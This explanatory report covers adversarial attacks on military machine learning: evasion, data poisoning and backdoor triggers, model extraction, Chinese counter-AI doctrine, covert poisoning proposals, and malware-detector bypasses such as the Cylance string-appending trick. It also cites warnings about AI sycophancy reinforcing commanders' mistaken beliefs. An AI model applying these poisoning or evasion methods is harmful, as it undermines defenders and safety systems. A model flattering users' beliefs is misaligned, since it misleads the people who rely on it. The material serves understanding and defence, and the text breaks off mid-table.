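# Machine learning against active opponents: military cyberdefence, intelligence collection and the battlefield

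## Why military machine learning faces opponents who try to defeat it

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it where they have more data than people can review. It flags suspicious files and traffic on computer networks, sorts intercepted calls, photographs and published text, and picks out vehicles and people on the battlefield. All of these uses are adversarial settings, meaning that an opponent benefits from the model's mistakes and tries to cause them.

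On a network, the opponent is an intruder, often working for a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, and a missed detection gives the intruder more time inside. Intruders can alter the program files they want someone to open, the traffic their tools generate and the hours they work. In intelligence collection, the opponent is the person or government under observation, who gains by avoiding notice or misleading analysts. They control which phone they carry, how they talk, when they transmit and what they publish where a collector will pick it up. On the battlefield, the opponent is the enemy force, which can alter the physical scene with paint, netting, reflectors and dummies. If the model misses a tank, the tank survives, and if it reports an inflatable tank, the attacker may waste a missile on it.

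Much academic research assumes an attacker who can edit the image on its way from the camera to the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report for RAND, an American research institute, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that anyone able to do this has already broken into the military's network and could do worse things there. They therefore assume that the opponent has to change the object itself or the signal it gives off. Shaza Arif, writing in 2025 for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site, also counts communication links and the places where a military stores and labels its data as exposed to attack. An opponent needs a hacker or a spy to reach those, but can rearrange objects on any ground it holds.

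Alhajjar notes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2022 chapter for a NATO air-power centre, that militaries most want to send machines into areas the enemy controls or contests, because those are the riskiest for soldiers. The enemy also has the most influence over what sensors detect in those areas.

### How a classifier learns, and what an opponent breaks

The basic tool is the classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, such as "malicious" or "clean", "truck" or "tank". Developers collect examples labelled with the right answer instead of writing down what a tank looks like. A training program then gradually adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the errors on those examples. The developers test the model on examples they held back, and if it gets 98 per cent of those right, they expect roughly 98 per cent in use.

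That expectation holds only if future inputs resemble past ones. It can fail without anyone intending it, as when a model trained on desert photographs is used in a forest. Any such difference between the training data and the data in use, intended or not, is a distribution shift. The shift is worse when an opponent causes it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained the difference in *Adversarial Classification*, using email spam as their example. Methods for handling ordinary drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier itself. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to insert words typical of honest mail and to break up telltale words with punctuation. When developers updated the filters, the spammers found new tricks. Using the filters had caused the data to change. The paper already listed intrusion detection, counter-terrorism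 and camouflage against aerial surveillance among the fields with the same problem.

A model's accuracy in testing is a poor guide to how well it will perform against an opponent who is trying to defeat it, because test accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody chose for their difficulty. If the model errs on 2 per cent of those inputs, the opponent will try to find inputs of that kind and use only them.

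Distortions designed to fool a model can cause far more errors than random noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this with images of handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. About half of the digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable to a person. When the researchers instead added distortions computed for a particular model, at about a sixteenth of the strength, that model classified none of the digits correctly.

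### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard terminology, separates attacks on a model during training from attacks on a model in use.

Evasion belongs to the second group. The opponent changes an input, such as a file or a vehicle's appearance, so that the trained model misclassifies it, but does not alter the model itself.

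Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or consults. It is harder to arrange because the opponent needs some control over that data, but a system that keeps retraining on whatever outsiders send it gives them that control. Vassilev and colleagues cite attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam classifier, so that later malicious messages would get through. Network monitors that learn what normal activity looks like have the same weakness. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), listed among their problems that an attacker might train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

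A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the classic form, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and labels those images falsely, so the model learns to associate the mark with the false label. The model performs normally in tests, because the test images lack the mark, but fails when the attacker displays it. The attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and the later input, though a supplier of the finished model or its training code can also plant a backdoor.

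In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the answers, and uses them to build an imitation. Extraction alone deceives no one, but Vassilev and colleagues describe it as often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker with a good copy can rehearse them in private.

How much the opponent knows also matters. In a white-box attack the opponent has full knowledge of the model, and in a black-box attack they know none of its internals. Zhang and colleagues expect a real military opponent to fall between the two, perhaps knowing the general design and guessing at the training data.

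Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection, because an attack built on one model often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues found this with networks of different designs, and even with networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. But the effect varied widely among their simple digit classifiers, where images distorted to fool one model caused error rates of 2 to 87 per cent on the others. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with no inside knowledge still did most of the damage done by one who had the model.

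The opponent also has to choose which error to cause. Concealing a real target or intruder causes a false negative (a miss), while showing a decoy causes a false positive (a false alarm). If concealment succeeds, the operator sees nothing wrong and may not learn of the model's weakness for months. Decoys do get noticed, and Zhang and colleagues observe that each one gives the operator a new example to train the model against. Meanwhile, decoys take up the time of the people who check the model's reports, and enough of them may force those people to ignore the model altogether.

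### Evasion as a cost problem

An opponent who wants to get past a model has to change something, and changes cost money, time or usefulness. Dalvi and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Call the original input x, the changed version x′, the cost of the change W(x, x′), and the classifier's verdict C(x′). The opponent's problem is then:

minimise W(x, x′), subject to C(x′) = "harmless" and x′ still doing its job

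The opponent goes ahead only if the lowest cost is less than the gain from fooling the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the "minimum cost camouflage" of x. They include the last condition in the costs, since a spammer will not edit a message so much that it no longer sells anything.

The filter they studied adds up points for separate features of a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a message is 2 points over the threshold and the spammer has three possible edits. The first removes 1.5 points and reduces the spammer's gain by 1, the second removes 1 point and reduces the gain by 2, and the third removes 2.5 points and reduces the gain by 4. The first two edits together bring the message under the threshold with the smallest loss, 3. The spammer makes them if getting through is worth 5 but leaves the message alone if it is worth 2.

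The same trade-off applies to malicious software, which must still run after its author disguises it, and to a speaker who distorts their voice but still needs the listener to understand. A defender can therefore do without an unfoolable model, as long as opponents lose more than they gain by fooling it. This is the attraction of sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor so that fooling one is not enough. A printed pattern that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar, so the opponent needs a second disguise that does not spoil the first.

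Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything about the other, including the model. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called this unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn just enough about a classifier to evade it. They found efficient ways to do this against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and showed that these methods worked on real spam data. Later research on black-box attacks and model extraction built on this work.

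Szegedy and colleagues carried the problem over to neural networks that classify images, with a different idea of cost. If r is the change to the picture, f the network and l the wrong label that the attacker wants, the task is:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r remaining a valid image

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, so the attacker seeks the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so the researchers approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that worked and that a person could hardly see. In one demonstration AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of subtly altered pictures "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

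More than a decade of research has not removed this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it in convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images. The best-known defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers to them, but this usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues still consider resisting evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

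Opponents may not bother with any of this. Someone hiding a truck can use a tarpaulin and does not mind if it shows, so pixel distance is an odd measure of the effort involved. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics. (A gradient is the calculation of which way to nudge each part of an input to push the model towards an error.) In one case, they examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

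*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, repeats the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. Outsiders cannot see the model's internals, and network monitors are not built to answer their queries. The absence of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because successful evasions go unrecorded. Still, attackers have no reason to use gradients if something simpler, such as blurring a logo, works.

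### Rare targets and false alarms

Most of what these models examine is innocent. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly what the model is looking for, may be one in thousands or millions, and this does something unintuitive to the value of an alarm. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of real cases that the model catches, and f for the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reasoning backwards from evidence to cause, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

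P(real | alarm) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a condition that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the condition and the test catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. So only 99 of the 10,098 positive results, about 1 per cent, are correct.

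When intrusions are rare, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends mostly on its false alarm rate. Axelsson imagined a small computer network in which 2 in every 100,000 records belonged to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, with the same false alarm rate, about 58 per cent would still be correct.

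People stop responding to alarms when most of them are false. Axelsson repeats an old piece of security lore that the time to beat a burglar alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An opponent can use decoys to create these conditions deliberately. In the example of the million people, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent halves the share of alarms that are real, to about one in 200.

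### The adaptation cycle

The opponent adapts, the operator notices, and the developers retrain and redeploy the model, which gives the opponent a reason to adapt again. This repeated sequence is the adaptation cycle.

Zhang and colleagues compare military machine learning with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side jammed, spoofed or listened to the other's radio and navigation signals. The Allied and Axis powers kept introducing new radio and radar equipment, and new devices to counter the other side's. Every piece of equipment would eventually fail, so the advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that the enemy had beaten a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement.

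Estimates of how long it takes to respond to an attack on a military AI system vary by step. Developing a software patch, a countermeasure or a new tactic takes days to weeks. Distributing the software takes hours, but training the people who work with it takes weeks. Noticing the attack in the first place has no typical duration, because it depends on luck, how often someone spot-checks the results, and whether statistical warnings go off.

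As a simplified example, suppose the opponent introduces an effective new trick every T days, and the operator needs R days after each trick appears to put a corrected model into use. The model is then out of date for a fraction R/T of the time, or always if R exceeds T. If T is 30 and R is 10, it is out of date a third of the time. If T falls to 7, the correction for the first trick arrives three days after the second trick appears, so the model is always out of date.

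This example is greatly simplified. It assumes that every new trick works, that each correction covers only the trick it answers, and that the opponent never returns to an old one. But it helps show which steps cause the most delay. If noticing the trick takes six of the ten days, retraining takes three and distributing the software takes one, then instant distribution saves only one day. Concealment makes noticing take longer, because nobody raises an alarm about a target that the model missed.

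The operator can also try to lengthen T by making each change expensive. Zhang and colleagues expect that hiding an object from a high-flying camera might take a pattern the size of a football field, and they doubt that anyone would keep repainting one if the other side could spot it within a few days. They also say an attack works only once after discovery, because the operator can easily retrain against that specific example.

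Dalvi and colleagues hoped to stay ahead of the opponent by training a classifier against its predicted best reply instead of waiting to see it. In spam experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed the standard method, but the approach relied on a reasonably accurate guess at the opponent's aims and the effort each change of tactics would take.

### How a military opponent differs from a spammer

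Researchers developed much of this theory by studying spam, and some of it does not apply well to war. A spammer needs each message to pay for itself, but a state at war can spend heavily on hiding one missile launcher, and it has engineers, intelligence services and test ranges to help. Alhajjar writes that the other side will have "the time, energy, and ability" to build such attacks. It can also prepare them in peacetime, as Chinese military writers propose.

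Military secrecy hinders both attackers and defenders. A spammer can open an account with the mail provider and send test messages until one gets through, but a general cannot submit photographs to the enemy's target detector and see the results. He has to rely on rougher evidence, such as which vehicles came back. The defender has a similar handicap, because the enemy does not announce new methods of concealment. Secrecy can also end abruptly through theft or the capture of a machine. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models for that event, each trained on a separate portion of the data, but found that splitting the data usually weakened the models too much to be worthwhile.

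Labelled examples are also scarcer in military work. Millions of people correct a spam filter by pressing a button marked "junk", but an army may have only a handful of pictures of a new enemy vehicle, taken while its crew was trying to hide it. The army may never find out whether the model identified the vehicle correctly. With so little data, retraining the model and measuring its error rate both become guesswork.

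When a spam filter makes a mistake, someone misses an email, whereas Alhajjar's example of a military mistake is an autonomous weapon that identifies friendly vehicles as enemy ones. The usual safeguard is to have a person check the model's output before anyone acts on it, but Arif points out that every check slows down a commander who is using AI for its speed.

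## China's plans for defeating an enemy's AI

Writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have described publicly how they would make an enemy's AI fail, an approach they call "counter-AI warfare". Singer and Graham (2025) cover these ideas, along with exercises and products on sale, in *To China's War Planners, AI Is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, an article for the American news site Defense One. They conclude that the PLA treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets and assigns work against each part.

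### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025, by their account, the military newspaper PLA Daily argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. In February 2020, the newspaper had described the same three things as ones China should build for itself. It named them as the sources of advantage in future war and predicted that the two sides would compete first for control of data (PLA Daily, 2020).

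An attack on data changes what the enemy's sensors pick up or what its models learn from. One method is to fit a vehicle with coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals, and even its engine vibration. This form of evasion is ambitious because it targets several kinds of sensor at once, and a single mismatch could give the vehicle away. The writers also propose poisoning the enemy's training data with corrupted examples.

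Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points. Some would interfere with "reward" signals, the scores that certain models are trained to maximise, so that the enemy's software wastes time on useless searches. PLA analysts also advise moving in unexpected ways, because a model trained on an army's habits may misinterpret departures from them. Any unit can try this without knowing how the enemy's software works, but crafted inputs are much harder to prepare. The analysts urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, which would require a stolen or captured copy, or a close imitation.

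The third kind of attack can work without fooling the model. PLA writers distinguish "hard-kill" strikes, which use weapons or hacking against data centres and communication links, from "soft-kill" attacks, which flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to use up the enemy's processing capacity. Suppose a headquarters can process 1,000 signals a minute and normally receives 800. If the enemy adds 1,200 false signals that the software cannot quickly discard, the headquarters can process only half of the 2,000 it now receives, and about 400 real signals go unexamined every minute, however accurate the model is on the signals it does process.

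Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026, according to *AI Warfare* by Wang, Makanju and Shao, but damage to a building does not show that any military model stopped working.

It is unclear how much of this is official policy. The vocabulary also varies. Singer and Graham cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that counts polluted data, backdoors and adversarial examples as "soft-kill" techniques, while the May article uses the term for electromagnetic flooding. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled war and kept its definitions deliberately vague. Newspaper commentary and journal articles show what officers discuss, and perhaps what the leadership is happy for them to discuss, but not what units have orders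 to do.

Still, these ideas appear in Chinese-language writing and have persisted for several years. In May 2020 a Chinese-language article in PLA Daily (2020) said that algorithms built on big data were still fragile against "poisonous data", and called breaking into a potential enemy's systems normal in war. 裴 and 石 (2026), of China's National Defence University, reported that experts expected "algorithm confrontation" to become more important.

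### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham open with an exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert, where two Chinese forces, Red and Blue, fought a mock battle at night. Blue attacked Red's artillery in waves, and plumes rose from what looked like destroyed batteries. Blue's units then began to move to avoid return fire, but the exercise controllers stopped the battle and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

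The Red commander explained afterwards that Red had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of real units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked these out as targets, and Blue fired at them. This revealed the positions of Blue's own guns, which Red then hit.

At Zhurihe, each shot at a decoy also exposed the gun that fired it, so Blue could have lost a real weapon by shooting at a fake one. This makes a decoy much more valuable than if it only absorbed a shell, in which case it would pay for itself only by costing less than the shell. Blue could have protected itself by checking targets more carefully before firing, but that would have given real guns more time to shoot or escape.

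The exercise is weak evidence that decoys defeat AI. Singer and Graham do not date it or explain what Blue's software contributed. Armies fooled human gunners with dummy artillery long before machine learning, and Blue's officers might have fallen for the decoys without any AI. A convincing test would compare Blue's results with and without the software, against the same decoys. The losses were also simulated, and the explanation came from the winning commander.

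Chinese forces also train to face deception themselves. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study describes a way for unmanned underwater vehicles attacking a surface vessel to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys, which imitate the sound of a ship. Singer and Graham want American forces to include real and fake targets in every major exercise, and to equip the units that play the enemy with AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits.

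Chinese companies sell equipment that would suit these plans. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false target signals. RealAI's RealSafe software automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model. The company sells it for defence, but it could also help an attacker find a model's weak points.

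Sales material does not establish that the PLA bought a product or that the product works against a modern detector. Another of the companies sells camouflage nets and smoke generators, which are also useful against human observers, so the market for them may have nothing to do with AI.

### Chinese worries about their own AI

Chinese experts expect their own AI to have many of the weaknesses they hope to exploit in an enemy's. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

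Their most basic complaint was about data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training models. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles, so a model trained on them would face a distribution shift on the first day of a war. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy added that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it.

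A war would supply more data, but some authors doubted that anyone could label it reliably when the enemy was using deception. At Zhurihe, for example, Blue's gunners hit decoys. If they had recorded those hits as destroyed artillery, and developers had retrained the targeting model on those records, the model would have learned to classify decoys as guns. The operator would have gone through the whole adaptation cycle and ended up with a worse model.

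The experts also worried about deliberate attacks. They warned that an enemy could contaminate training data, that adversarial examples could mislead neural networks, and that camouflage and false targets could fool Chinese sensors. Some pointed out that a larger store of data is harder to protect. They said China could not be sure whether an enemy had entered its networks, which made it harder to trust the AI that ran on them.

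Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, so testing offered limited reassurance. The experts also complained that experiments were expensive and that China lacked common standards for them. Some called for standard sets of test data for AI-enabled missiles. These would make results comparable, but a missile could pass the tests and still fail against a disguise that the testers had not thought of.

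Bresnick cautions that many of the articles' authors had no access to secret programmes, that those who did would be unlikely to write about them, and that censorship may have removed some criticism. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations for improvement as signs of present weakness. This is sensible, but it could exaggerate the problems, since people also recommend improvements to things that work. The articles are also now at least four years old, so some of the problems may have been fixed.

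In August 2025 China's own Ministry of State Security warned that false and biased material was contaminating the data used to train civilian AI. Science and Technology Daily (2025), reporting the warning, cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2 per cent when 0.01 per cent of the training text was false, and by 7.2 per cent when 0.001 per cent was. A tenfold cut in false text therefore reduced the effect by only about a third. These figures are for models that generate text, so they do not show how easily someone could corrupt a system that recognises tanks.

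More recent military writers pay close attention to the commander who uses the system. In 2021 the emphasis was on speed. PLA Daily (2021) estimated that a full cycle of observing, deciding and acting had taken about three days in the 1991 Gulf War and ten minutes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it said that decisions based only on a commander's experience were slow. Singer and Graham report that by April 2025 the newspaper was warning that commanders could become dependent on the technology and amplify biases in its training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers would practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine. Later commentary recommended that instructors observe when officers overrode a wrong algorithm and hear their reasons.

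In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give users the answers they want. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" to operations. A model trained on people's approval may produce answers that support a commander's mistaken belief and omit the alternatives. PLA Daily traced the problem to training methods and human feedback, so it can arise without enemy involvement, but it could make an enemy's deception more effective. If a commander already expects an attack from the north, a few decoys there may be enough to deceive them, because the software will help them explain away evidence of an attack from the south.

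The warnings continued in November with PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in AI-assisted command, which said that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it. In December, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), on the skills commanders need to cope with algorithms, described human judgement as irreplaceable in decisions about war. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. The newspaper's own figures from 2021 give one reason for doubt, because an officer has very little time to work out that the machine is wrong if a decision cycle lasts minutes or less.

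### Proposals to poison a rival's data

China's potential opponents have published similar ideas. In March 2025, two months before PLA Daily described its three kinds of attack, the American defence news site C4ISRNET published an opinion piece, *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), that called for a doctrine of "AI counter measures". The piece proposed polluting large language models and using radio-frequency weapons against the hardware that AI runs on. It also suggested exploiting enemy leaders' biases to degrade their AI, which is close to the weakness that worried PLA Daily a year later.

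張's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, a Taiwanese navy journal article on changes in PLA wargaming, recommends using contaminated data and tactical deception against the PLA's AI decision systems. Taiwan's plans depend partly on hiding its forces so that they survive an attack. 張 fears that the PLA's software can infer where those forces are from incomplete information. Better hiding would not solve this, so 張 wants Taiwan to feed the software misleading information as well.

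The most detailed proposal is for covert action in peacetime. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data used to train rivals' military models. A poisoned model might misidentify American vehicles, either generally or only when a chosen trigger is present. Conti thinks recruiting an insider would be the most effective way to deliver the data, but also the hardest and riskiest. American law would require the president to approve such an operation and Congress to be notified. The article, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, gives Conti's personal view and is not US policy.

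Conti cites no case in which a state has poisoned a military model's training data, and concedes that poisoning makes a mistake more likely but cannot guarantee one. Defenders can check where their data came from, look for anomalies and watch how the finished model behaves. The attacker may not be able to find out whether the poisoning survived retraining until a war begins.

Data poisoning may help even if it fails, because, Conti argues, a rival that distrusts its targeting software may hesitate or go back to slower human decisions. The Chinese experts in Bresnick's study were already uneasy about intruders they could not detect, so suspicion of sabotage alone might have some effect. But the United States is vulnerable to the same tactic, and Conti thinks it especially so because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

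Conti also expects that some rivals would keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroyed things. A targeting model that has learned to overlook American vehicles could pick out something else instead, possibly civilians, and the rival could blame the United States if it found evidence of tampering. Conti proposes designing the poison to take effect only in narrow military situations, but the attacker would then have to predict how a model it does not control will behave in a future war.

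## Malware detectors and the defence of Ukraine's networks

Malware is software that spies on, hijacks or damages a computer against its owner's wishes. Antivirus companies have used machine learning for more than a decade to recognise malware that nobody has seen before, and malware writers keep looking for ways to evade detection. In 2022, as part of its war against Ukraine, Russia used a series of new destructive programs against Ukrainian government networks. The fullest public account of how well the defences worked comes from Microsoft, which supplied some of them.

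### How a detector judges a program

The older way to recognise malware is by its signature, a pattern such as a distinctive sequence of bytes in the file. Signatures cause few false alarms, but someone has to find and study the malware before writing one, and a small change to the file can stop the signature from matching.

A learned detector identifies malware by traits that malicious programs tend to share. Static analysis examines a file before it runs. Software turns the file into a list of numbers, called features, and the model calculates a score from them. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the features in EMBER2024, a public collection of files for training and testing detectors. These features include the header fields that the operating system uses to load the program, the details of any certificate identifying its publisher, and pieces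 of text that match any of 76 patterns. A common type of model passes the features through hundreds of small decision trees, each of which slightly raises or lowers the score. One tree might raise the score of a program that has no valid certificate and contains a web address.

Dynamic analysis examines what the program does while it runs, either on the real computer or in a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspicious files. A program that overwrites thousands of documents in a minute looks suspicious even if its file seemed harmless. On a real computer, however, some documents are lost before this behaviour is noticed, and malware in a sandbox may detect the sandbox and do nothing.

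The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector blocks any program that scores above it. A low threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate software. Investigators who know an intruder is inside a network will accept many false alarms to find every malicious file, while an office that needs its computers to keep working will not. An agency that has to inspect every file may do without a threshold and use the scores to decide which files its analysts open first.

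*EMBER2024* (2025) gives researchers data on more than 3.2 million files in six formats. The basic detector released with it catches 94.48 per cent of the malware in the ordinary test set, at a threshold where it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless files. If one new file in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for every piece of malware it caught. Anyone using it on a real network would need a stricter threshold, and would catch less malware.

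The collection also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that at first got past every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with dozens of products at once. The basic detector does much worse on these, partly because the researchers chose files that had already got past many detectors, and such files are likely to get past one more. But attackers can choose in the same way, by trying several versions of a program on the products their victims use and releasing the one that nothing flags.

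### Changing a program without breaking it

An attacker can slightly change every pixel of a photograph and still have a photograph, but one wrong byte in an instruction can crash a program. Many of a program's features also cannot change by small amounts, because a program either calls a certain Windows function or does not. The condition set by Dalvi and colleagues, that an altered input must still do its job, therefore rules out most possible changes to a program.

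Attackers therefore often alter parts of the file that the computer never executes. They also "pack" programs, wrapping them in a compressed or encrypted shell that opens when the program starts. Even packing can stop a program from working. Some installers check their own contents, and packing one of these can produce a valid file that does nothing. TechSpective (2017) explained this problem in an article about Cylance, an American antivirus company that packed real malware to make test samples.

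Broken samples can distort tests of malware detectors. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* describes a trial of 48 samples supplied by Cylance, in which its own product caught all 48 and competing products caught fewer. Nine of the samples turned out to be harmless, so a product that correctly ignored them lost marks. The same problem can make attacks look more successful than they are, because a researcher who disguises a program and never runs it may count a file that no longer works as a successful evasion.

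A public contest in 2019 dealt with this by running the entries in a sandbox. The organisers gave entrants 50 malicious Windows programs and full access to three machine-learning detectors, and asked them to get every program past every detector without changing what the programs did. The winner, William Fleshman, succeeded with all 50. The detectors were open research models that examined files only before they ran, so the result does not carry over directly to a commercial product with several layers of defence. But it does show that a skilled attacker with full knowledge of a static detector can evade it while keeping the malware working.

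### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a company in Sydney, analysed Cylance's commercial antivirus software, which scored files with a neural network. They found that the model was strongly biased towards a particular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had made an exception for some of the game's files, perhaps because the detector kept raising false alarms about them.

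The researchers added text from the game's main program to the end of malicious files. The computer never executed the added text, so the malware worked as before, but its score changed enough for Cylance's software to let it through. According to Skylight's own figures, reported in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the trick worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

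The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for reports of software flaws, put the reported success rate at about 85 per cent in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance's internal tests produced a rate of 50 per cent, and the company disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as "universal". The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because even at 50 per cent a few tries with different files will usually be enough, and none requires any knowledge of neural networks.

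Cylance issued a fix three days after it learned of the problem, and most customers received it automatically. The company added checks for tampering to stop planted text from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance considered the problem fully solved, but the CERT Coordination Center wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made tampering harder. It advised developers to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside their models.

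### The wipers of 2022

A wiper is malware that destroys the data on a computer. One called WhisperGate struck Ukrainian organisations in January 2022. On 23 February, hours before the Russian invasion, the Slovak security company ESET announced it had found a second wiper on hundreds of machines in Ukraine. Most researchers called it HermeticWiper, and Microsoft called it FoxBlade. Zetter reported in *Second Wiper Attack Strikes Systems in Ukraine and Two Neighboring Countries* that it had hit a Ukrainian bank and two contractors in Latvia and Lithuania that worked for the Ukrainian government.

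ESET (2022) found that the attackers had built a separate program to spread HermeticWiper inside a network once they had broken in. On 24 February they used a third wiper, IsaacWiper, on a government network. The next day they released a new version that logged its actions, possibly because the first had failed to wipe some of its targets. ESET could not yet attribute the attacks to a known group. Traces in the malware suggested that the attackers had been planning for several months, so at least some of the new programs were probably ready before the invasion began.

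CaddyWiper and DoubleZero followed in March. Industroyer2 appeared in April. It attacks equipment that controls industrial processes such as electricity supply. By June Microsoft had counted eight destructive programs, which the attackers had tried to use against 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies.

Many of these attacks succeeded. In *Microsoft Issues Report of Russian Cyberattacks against Ukraine*, Schneier (2022) quotes Microsoft's finding that nearly 40 attacks between 23 February and 8 April permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of organisations. In the same April report, Microsoft (2022) said that 32 per cent of the destructive incidents affected Ukrainian government bodies and more than 40 per cent were aimed at critical infrastructure.

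The attackers both wrote new programs and altered existing ones. IBM's *New destructive malware used in cyber attacks on Ukraine* found no shared code between WhisperGate and HermeticWiper, and Microsoft saw the attackers make slight changes to their malware with each wave to avoid detection. Such changes work well against signatures. They may also have lowered some learned detector's score, but nobody has published evidence that the attackers designed them for that purpose.

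Microsoft responded quickly to FoxBlade, but it relied on analysts rather than machine learning. They took the malware apart, named it and alerted Ukraine's cyberdefence authority. Within three hours they had updated Microsoft's virus detection to block it, according to a New York Times story reposted by WebJosh. By then the wiper had already reached its first victims, and the new signature could protect only computers that the malware had not yet reached.

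### What Microsoft credited to machine learning

Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine*, published in June 2022 with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, argued that Ukraine had withstood a high percentage of the destructive cyberattacks against it. It gave part of the credit to advances in threat intelligence, "including the use of artificial intelligence". Threat intelligence is the study of attackers and their methods, and much of it is done by people.

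The report describes one case in which machine learning stopped wiper malware, which a Russian military intelligence unit aimed at a shipping company in Lviv in March. A group of models combined signals from the company's network with others from Microsoft's cloud service and blocked the malware the first time they encountered it, with no person involved. Learned detection is meant to work this way, without needing a signature for the malware. But Microsoft said this level of detection did not yet work outside cloud services, and much of the Ukrainian government had been running on servers in its own buildings.

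The report gives several other reasons why the damage was limited, and most of them do not depend on a model's judgement:

| Measure | How it worked | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detection | Models scored unfamiliar software | One block, at the Lviv shipping company |
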